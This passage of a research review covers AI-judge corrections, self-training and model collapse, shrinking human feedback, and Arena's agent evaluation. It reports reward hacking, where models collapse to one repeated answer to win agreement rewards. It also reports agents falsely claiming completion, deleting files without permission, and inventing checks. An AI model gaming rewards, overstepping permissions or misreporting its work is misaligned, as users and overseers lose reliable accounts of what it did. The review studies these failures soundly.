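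$$\text{estimate} = \text{votes}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\text{AI}_{\text{pool}} - \text{AI}_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction and gives 56%, while λ = 0 uses only the votes and gives 55%. The method estimates the best λ from the data. In the example, the best λ is about a third for a judge with 67% agreement, which gives 55.3%, and about 0.7 for a judge with 85% agreement, which gives 55.7%. Using the weaker judge has the same effect as collecting only about 12% more votes, while using the stronger one has the same effect as collecting nearly twice as many.

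To rank models, Sargent and colleagues build the same correction into the Bradley–Terry formula. They also give more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, as Chiang and colleagues did at Arena. Without these weights, a platform that mostly shows its leading models would get misleading margins of error.

A test of the method used answers from ten models, with 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the AI judges labelled. The margins of error were 19% narrower than with votes alone, which would otherwise take about 50% more votes. The method correctly identified the best model with statistical confidence in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for votes alone. Using the AI judges alone gave narrow margins of error but wrong results.

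However, this test used votes simulated by a Skywork reward model. Such a model probably agrees with LLM judges more often than arena visitors do, so the method might help a live site less. Arena could check this by hiding most of its existing votes, applying the method to the rest, and comparing the resulting ranking with the full one.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that a platform can't phase out human votes. As long as people's choices are partly unpredictable, it has to keep collecting votes on every pair of models whose win rate it wants to estimate with the usual precision, although a good judge reduces how many it needs. The votes also have to be recent, since old ones would correct the judge towards the standards of the people who cast them.

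The same idea works for training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled set doesn't generally remove the judge's bias, since 1,000 human labels among 100,000 make up only 1% of the data. Instead, they calculate the DPO training loss on the AI labels and subtract an estimate of the error. They estimate the error by comparing the loss on the human-labelled pairs under each kind of label. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the method reweights the human-labelled pairs to match the AI-labelled ones. In their experiments, the results approached those of training entirely on human or other trusted labels.

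All these corrections move the AI judge's labels towards the preferences of whoever supplied the sample. If a crowd that likes bold text supplied it, the corrected labels will favour bold text too. An operator who cares more about accuracy can have experts judge the sample instead. At the Berkeley students' pace, 1,000 comparisons would take 50 to 83 hours. The AI judge would then apply the experts' standard to far more comparisons than the experts could read.

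## Training models on their own output

Models usually write the answers that people or AI judges compare. In self-training, a developer has a model write several answers to each prompt, keeps the best ones, trains the next version on them, and repeats the process with that version. This needs far less human writing than training on human examples, but any biases or oversights in selecting the answers carry over into later versions.

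### Who or what selects the answers

When Meta built the chat version of Llama 2, it used human preferences to select which of the model's answers to train on. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected annotators' comparisons in batches and used them to train better reward models. It then sampled several answers to each prompt from its latest model and trained on those the reward model scored highest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human comparisons. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved.

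A model can also grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each one out of five, three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

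Yuan and colleagues did this twice, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its performance in mathematics and logic didn't improve, which suggested to them that the training mainly helped it make better use of its existing knowledge.

Where an automatic check exists, such as a unit test, it can do the selecting instead.

### Repetition without selection

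If nobody selects the answers used for training, rare content disappears first. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is in verse, and the next version is trained only on a sample of 1,000 answers. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no verse. In that case, the new version won't write any, and neither will the versions trained on its output.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text generated by the one before. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text, was 34 for the version trained on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points in later versions. When each later version was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance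 fell only slightly.

Developers don't normally throw away their old data, though. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the training data in each round and adding to it. Their language models, which also had at most 125 million parameters, learned from simple children's stories. Replacing the data made each version worse than the last, while adding to it kept the error steady or reduced it. An image model still lost details such as glasses when data was added, but more slowly than when it was replaced.

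Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if data accumulate, because the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². *Position* (2025), in its review of the dispute, stresses that this holds even though the original data become a tiny part of the whole.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the share of generated data shrinks towards zero. But it defines collapse as a lasting gap between training on mixed data and training on the same amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that keeps growing. Both results can be true, because keeping the original data can stop the error from growing, but generated text may still be less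 useful than the same amount of real text.

### How a modest taste takes over

Selection can keep bad answers out of the training data, but it also narrows what a model writes. Suppose half of a model's answers are of type A and half of type B, and A wins 60% of the comparisons between them. The developer draws random pairs, keeps each winner and trains the next version on the winners. If A's share is p, both answers in a pair are A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share in the next version is therefore

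$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)(0.6)$$

| Rounds of selection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of type A | 50% | 55% | 60% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

B nearly disappears, although it wins 40% of the comparisons in every round. Weaker preferences change the mix more slowly. The French voters' preference for bold text, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52.6%, would raise the share of bold answers from 50% to 63% in ten rounds.

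Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this. In each round, a selector picks one of K candidates, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula for a reward r. The next model trains only on the winners. The average of eʳ then grows by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

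Here Var is the variance among the current model's answers, and r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. As long as some answers earn more than others, the average keeps rising. It approaches the maximum, and the differences in reward vanish.

The proof assumes that the selectors' preferences never change and that each model perfectly reproduces the distribution of the selected answers. It also assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the first model sometimes writes answers whose reward is close to that limit. With very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty for ten rounds is a tenth of the penalty for one.

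Original data help here too. In the example, A's share levels off at 55% if half of every training set is the original even mix of A and B, and at 79% if only a tenth is. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if selected answers make up less than 1/K of the training set.

They tested the theory on a generator of small images showing ten kinds of object. When they rewarded pictures of planes, the generator came to produce almost nothing else. They then rewarded any picture that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever it showed. Some kinds of object still crowded out others, presumably because the classifier found them easier to recognise. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the ten kinds stayed roughly equally common.

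### Whether a minority's taste survives

Real selectors disagree, which might preserve some variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a training loop that switches at random between two tastes when selecting answers. They proved that answers suited to each taste can survive, in proportions close to how often each taste is used. The tastes have to be clearly distinct, and the main proof assumes that selectors choose from many candidates.

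That assumption matters for arenas, which show two answers at a time. Suppose 70% of selectors always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. With a very large number of candidates, all selectors can find the answer they prefer, so B keeps its 30%. With pairs, people who prefer B often see two As and have to pick one. A's share then follows the earlier formula with 0.7 in place of 0.6, and B's share falls to zero. With four candidates, B settles at about 12%. With K candidates, a minority's favourite survives in this example only if the minority makes up more than 1/K of the selectors.

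Falahati and colleagues' image experiment also shows how easily a minority taste can lose its effect. When two tastes had equal influence, the generator's output was as varied as an even mix of three kinds of object. With a 60 to 40 split, that fell to 2.2 kinds, and with a 70 to 30 split to barely more than one, about the same as with no minority at all. With five equally influential tastes, it rose to 5.4 kinds.

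### When a model is its own judge

Later methods try to fix two weaknesses of self-rewarding. One is that the model gets little practice at judging, so Meta-Rewarding (2024) also has the model compare its own judgments and train on the better ones. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this brought the model's judgments closer to those of GPT-4 and people, but the gains slowed in later rounds.

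The other weakness is that a model's worst answers improve along with its best, so it learns less from each pair. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the rejected answers from the original model and uses a more advanced version to help choose the preferred ones. Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after this training, and 19.7% after ordinary self-rewarding with the same computing resources.

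Few of these methods work entirely without people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many still rely on human-written prompts, human examples at the start or grading formats that people designed. The largest published case, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also relies on some human input. The model grades its own answers against written criteria on tasks a program can't check, and training improves its grading along with its writing. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made it, says this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

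Training without any outside reference is much riskier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement.

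*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was asked how much sugar a solution needed. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

Training against a separate AI judge can also end up making a model worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdicts. The model's score on an independent rating rose to 803, then fell to 501. By that point, a model trained against a judge without special training had reached 542. A trained judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first kept its advantage over the untrained judge throughout.

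Stopping training at the right moment would have preserved the gains, but identifying that moment requires a measure the model isn't training on. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that a judge did more harm by rewarding wrong answers than by failing to reward right ones, so discarding doubtful answers is safer than keeping them. Researchers still disagree about when training without any labels works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

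### What automatic checks leave out

A reliable check of the output prevents many of these failures. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a model on another model's answers to arithmetic problems. Without checking, the new model did worse than the one that wrote the answers, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect check, its accuracy nearly doubled.

Most checks are imperfect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved for linear regression that filtering can improve a model at first, but repeated rounds pull it towards whatever the checker treats as correct. If the checker is biased, the early gains stall and may reverse. Stricter filtering changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. The same applies whether the checker is a program, a stronger model or a person.

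Training a model on its own output can reduce variety even when the check on that output is perfect. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If after training it always solves the first and never solves the second, its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 50%, but the number of problems it can solve falls from two to one. Researchers often see a milder form of this pattern when they train models with verifiable rewards.

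Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the loss of diversity to pass/fail rewards. A model that can produce five correct solutions gets the same reward for using all of them as for repeating one, so the reward doesn't favor keeping the other four. Training also reinforces a correct answer more often if the model already gave it often. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a partial remedy. When researchers trained a model only on problems with no recorded success, it solved a larger number of difficult problems within 256 attempts than it had before training.

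### How much applies to large models

Most of the evidence that self-training works comes from large models, while the evidence that it destroys variety comes mainly from theory and small models. The Llama models and DeepSeek-V4 show that developers can use human selection or self-grading in large systems. The experiments on lost rare content used language models with at most 125 million parameters. Those on competing tastes used small image generators and GPT-2, an early language model, and the collapses under majority voting occurred in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. None of these studies tested a large model over many rounds of selection with a fixed taste and no fresh data.

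It is also unclear whether today's large models have become alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a prominent claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Much of the measured similarity arose because the answers responded to the same prompt, and changing the instructions made them more varied. Some similarity remained, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open how serious the problem is. Even if models are alike, self-training may not be the cause, since developers also train on much of the same public text.

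### What platforms need to check

Choosing between two answers takes much less work than writing a good one, so votes are valuable for self-training. But repeated training makes flaws in the votes more serious, because a mistake that many voters share, even one that moves a leaderboard by only a few points, can shift the model a little further in every round.

Votes alone won't reveal the loss of variety, so a developer has to measure it directly. In the example, a model that always gave answer A would beat the original, evenly mixed model in 55% of comparisons. A leaderboard would show this as a gain of 35 points, even though the new model had stopped giving an answer that won 40% of the time. Sorting 400 answers from each version into types would measure A's share to within about five percentage points, which is enough to detect the change from 50% to 60% after two rounds.

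Voters also can't restore what a developer has already filtered out. *The Alignment Game* (2025) simulates a loop in which a model's owner selects training data first and the public then selects from the model's output. When their tastes didn't overlap, the results stayed within the range the owner preferred, and the public could only choose within it. Platforms can counter this by including models from developers with different priorities and asking voters what both answers lacked.

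Dishonest votes also become more dangerous when models train on their own output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), malicious selections steered an image generator away from what people preferred, and adding a limited amount of real data didn't prevent it. A developer who plans to train on votes has more reason to screen voters than one who only wants a ranking.

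Some human judgments should not be used in the selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better on a small test. Scores on that test exaggerated the improvement, much as private testing does on a leaderboard. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 percentage points. A platform could reserve some prompts and voters for comparing each new model with the one that started the loop.

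## How AI feedback affects the supply of human feedback

Developers that train with AI judges still need some human judgments to check the results. Those judgments could become scarcer because developers buy fewer of them, because people have less reason to offer them, or because paid annotators pass the work to a chatbot. AI feedback directly causes only the first. For example, someone may stop posting on a forum because an assistant answers their questions, and they would have stopped even if its developer had trained it entirely on human votes.

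### What developers buy from people

Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models for customers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for those six months.

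For comparison, LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. That figure covers one family of models, while Mercor's covers many customers, but developers are clearly still paying people.

Developers are also paying people for work other than rating answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. Participants spent hours on each task, making up a question that a user might ask a chatbot, then writing an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for a good one. The feature traces such projects to developers' worry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Software can test whether code runs, so developers paid professionals to define similar tests for other kinds of work.

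An AI judge can then apply these criteria. Suppose a lawyer lists ten things that a good review of a lease should mention, including the clause that lets the landlord raise the rent. The judge checks each answer against the list, and the share of items the answer covers becomes the reward. The lawyer writes the list once, and the judge can use it on thousands of answers during training. In this case AI feedback makes an hour of expert work more valuable, so it can increase the demand for experts.

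A developer could, however, spend much more on people and still collect far fewer preference labels. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for a civil rights attorney, roughly 30 times what HUMAINE paid its participants. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. At that rate, a list of criteria that takes three hours to write costs $135, about as much as 45 of HUMAINE's comparisons.

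People still provide ordinary ratings, too. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days, then offered her work grading conversations between a chatbot and real users. She assessed whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Developers still pay Arena for analyses of its visitors' votes.

Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models become more capable. He runs Mercor, so he has an interest in saying so, but investors had just put $750 million into the company at a $20 billion valuation. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

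Some signs suggest that developers may buy less human feedback. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which OpenAI's yearly spending on training data falls from $500 million to $200 million. The forecast covers training data in general, so it doesn't show that OpenAI expected to buy fewer human judgments. In July 2026 Mercor itself bought Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where models learn by completing tasks. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some settings. People still have to design the tasks, but a developer can reuse an environment many times.

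Cheap AI labels may have led developers to rely less on general ratings, but two other changes at about the same time may also have contributed. Models became good enough at everyday chat that ordinary raters had less to correct, and developers turned to agents and professional work. Separating the causes would require data on what a developer spent on the same kind of task before and after it adopted AI labels, which developers don't normally publish.

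### Proxy votes that depend on real ones

Arena's use of AI feedback is a clearer case of partial substitution. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before people have voted on it. The new model answers prompts from recent battles, and a reward model trained on millions of votes scores each new answer and an answer from the original battle to produce a proxy vote. This produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days, and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

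Arena tested the method with a reward model trained only on data through April 2026. For models released later, its ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. It also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart.

A developer could use such scores to collect fewer votes. Testing 50 private versions with 3,000 votes each takes 150,000 votes. If the developer first used AutoEval to cut the 50 versions to five, it would need only 15,000 votes, but it might discard a version that people would have liked.

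The test covered three months at most, so it doesn't show how long an old reward model stays accurate. Arena says training has to keep up with changes in users' preferences and in the models, so the method still depends on fresh votes.

### Fewer forum posts to vote on

The best evidence that AI reduced a source of human feedback comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

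The comparison matters because Stack Overflow was already losing activity before ChatGPT. A general decline in forum use would have affected the other sites too, so the 25% is good evidence that ChatGPT caused a drop. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has since fallen much further, from more than 100,000 a month in late 2022 to a few thousand by the end of 2025. AI's share of the later decline is harder to estimate, because people almost everywhere can now use a capable assistant, which leaves no good comparison group.

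Preference data can shrink faster than the forum, because a pair requires at least two answers to the same question. If questions get 1.5 answers on average and answers arrive at random, about 44% of questions will get two or more. If the average halves to 0.75, only 17% will. If the number of questions also halves, the number with a usable pair falls by about 80%.

Participation may fall less on other forums. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, found no comparable decline in Reddit's developer communities, and suggested that social ties keep people there. Reddit has also been a source of preference pairs. Old forum votes remain available, but they can't show which answers programmers prefer to questions about new software.

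### Feedback that stays inside one product

People who are happy with one assistant have little reason to visit an arena, but they may still rate its answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported that users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Companies rarely publish how often users press thumbs up or down. If one message in 1,000 led to a rating, OpenAI would receive 18 million ratings a week, about twice the total votes on Arena's text leaderboard since 2023.

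The public supply of feedback could shrink while the total grows. A university laboratory can download compar:IA's votes but not ChatGPT's ratings. As people settle on a few large products, the companies that run them gain data and everyone else has to recruit voters.

Low response rates also make the ratings hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, and one in 1,000 satisfied users leaves a rating, compared with five in 1,000 dissatisfied users. Thumbs down will make up 36% of the ratings, although only 10% of users are dissatisfied. If satisfied users later stop rating, the model will seem to have got worse.

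### What Arena's growth measures

Arena's reported vote totals suggest that far more people now enjoy comparing models. *LMArena*, a Contrary Research analysis (Zhang, 2025), gave a total of 3.5 million votes in September 2025. Angelopoulos reported 82 million in June 2026, about 23 times as many.

The two totals almost certainly count different things. LMArena (2026) said its January total of 50 million covered text, vision, web development, search, video and images. Comparing totals for each leaderboard is fairer. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) and *Image Edit Arena* (2025) give the figures for December 2025. Later figures come from Arena's (2026) May page for image editing and its November pages for text and image editing.

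| Date | Text votes | Image-editing votes | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | – | – | 3.5 million |
| December 2025 | 4.7 million | 20.1 million | – |
| January 2026 | – | – | 50 million |
| May 2026 | – | 26.8 million | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 82 million |
| November 2026 | 9.2 million | 32.0 million | – |

The September figure probably covered only text, since it fits the later text totals. If so, text votes grew about 2.6-fold in 14 months. Much of the remaining growth came from images. By December 2025, a single Google model had appeared in 9.4 million of the 20.1 million image-editing votes, and many of those voters may have come to try a popular new image tool.

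LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had another 3.8 million votes in December, which brings the total for the three leaderboards to 28.6 million, far below the 50 million that the company announced weeks later. Other leaderboards can account for some of the difference, and the company may also count votes that don't affect any ranking. Later totals will also include image comparisons inside Agent Mode, which now count as votes according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

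Daily averages are a better measure of participation. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the text leaderboard gained about 12,800 votes a day, compared with fewer than 4,000 a day in the 2023–24 log. Image-editing votes fell from about 43,000 a day between December and May to 30,000 a day between May and November.

Text voting on Arena grew as AI judges became common, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in human feedback. AI may still have reduced participation, but Arena also gained publicity, money and better models to offer for free, which could have offset the loss. Nobody knows how many more people would have voted if they had been less satisfied with their usual assistant.

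### When paid people ask a chatbot

Some of the feedback that developers buy may not be human. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier that recognises machine-written summaries to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

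The sample contained fewer than 50 summaries, and summarising is an easy task to hand to a chatbot. Clicking on the better of two answers takes less effort than asking a chatbot which one to click, so the share of ordinary votes made with a chatbot is probably lower. Annotators are more tempted to use one when they have to compare long reports or write reasons. A chatbot can also quickly do Katya's task of writing ideal answers and criteria.

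More recent research suggests that AI use is common in paid surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants recruited online said they had used AI for written answers. Some people won't admit to it, so the true share may be higher.

Detecting AI-generated responses has become harder. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The result doesn't show how many participants use such agents, but passing these checks is no longer good evidence that a person answered. Classifiers that look for machine-written text can't help when participants vote by clicking, because there is no text to check.

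Prevention works somewhat better. In a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved the use of language models by asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer, which may catch pasting from a chatbot on the same machine but not consulting one on a phone.

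Even modest contamination can make AI judges look better than they are. Suppose a judge agrees with real voters 67% of the time, but a quarter of the "human" labels secretly come from the same judge. Measured agreement rises to about 75%, and an operator who relies on that figure may buy fewer human labels.

Contamination also weakens corrections. If a judge overestimates a model's win rate by 4 points and a quarter of the human sample is contaminated, the measured error is only 3 points on average, and collecting more labels from the same source won't recover the missing point. The error can also favour particular companies. Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, so if annotators all consult the same assistant, their labels may favour its answers too.

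Pay and weak supervision give people a reason to use AI to write their responses. Arena's visitors are unpaid, so they have much less to gain from automating their votes, unless they want a particular model to win.

### Judging work that takes hours

Agents create a separate problem, because someone who asks for a working website can't judge it by reading two answers side by side. Running two agents for every request also doubles the computation. Arena's Agent Mode therefore uses one main model per session, chosen at random, so users don't vote between two answers.

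Arena (2026) ranks these models with a method it calls causal tracing. For a given measure of success, the score of model m is essentially

$$\text{net improvement}_m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_k$$

Here Ȳ_m is the average result in sessions with model m, and M is the number of models. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average across all models is 62%, its net improvement is 8 percentage points. Because Arena assigns models at random, no model should systematically receive easier requests. The calculation also gives more weight to recent sessions, so the ranking reflects how people use agents now.

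Arena began with five measures and has since dropped one that counted calls to tools that don't exist. Arena (2026) describes the four that counted equally toward the overall score in November.

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's final verdict is approval | Button |
| Praise vs complaint | The user praises more often than they complain | Messages |
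| Steerability | The user accepts the response to a correction | Messages |
| Bash reliability | The agent makes few command errors and recovers quickly | Results of commands |

Only the last signal doesn't depend on the user's reaction. Bash is a program that runs typed commands, and the computer reports whether a command failed. The other three signals determine three quarters of the score and still depend on people, who give feedback here by pressing a button or complaining instead of choosing between two responses.

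Feedback collected during real work can cover many tasks. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions in one week. Users can also see whether a program runs or a file opens, which is better evidence than how an answer looks. Agent Mode doesn't reveal the model's name after feedback, which removes one reason to click at random but also one reason to give feedback.

Some of the new signals are hard to compare between models. Suppose users correct one model 100 times in 1,000 tasks, mostly over trivial mistakes, and accept 80 of its fixes. They correct another model only 20 times in as many tasks, over difficult problems, and accept 10 fixes. The first model scores 80% for steerability and the second 50%, although the first leaves 20 mistakes unfixed and the second 10. Random assignment makes the two models' tasks comparable overall, but not the subsets in which users made corrections.

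Arena may also switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail. This spares the user a broken session, but it could hide a model's failures unless the analysis accounts for the switch.

Users can also approve work that they haven't checked. Agent Mode wrote about 1,000 lines of code per coding session in that week, more than most people will read. Arena found that agents sometimes present a task as complete when part of it is undone. A user who believes such an agent may press "approve", much as a voter may trust a citation without opening it.

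The Alignment Index, the ranking of models' behaviour that Arena released with its October funding round, measures some of these failures directly. It counts unauthorised actions, false claims of completion, and cases where an agent attributes something to the user that contradicts the evidence. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found agents that had deleted files without permission or claimed checks they had never performed. Such failures can matter a great deal to users who never notice them, so counting satisfied users is a poor way to find them.

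People can still vote on agents side by side when the tasks are shorter. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes from people comparing 12 anonymous agents that operated computers in matched conditions. Voters cared most about whether the agent had done the task correctly, but they also preferred agents that interacted well and corrected their own mistakes. With about 370 votes per agent, a rating would have a margin of error of roughly 36 points even if every vote were decisive.

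The two kinds of data also have different uses in training. An agent session normally provides only one result, not the pair that DPO needs. A developer can instead train a model to predict approval from single sessions, but that model may learn to produce work that looks finished.

To help catch this, a platform could contact a random sample of users a week after they approved a task and ask whether the result still worked. If one in ten replied, the platform would need to ask about 4,000 people to get 400 replies, a number equal to 2.5% of the tasks in the week that Arena described. People whose program had broken might be more likely to answer, so the platform should also check some of the results itself.
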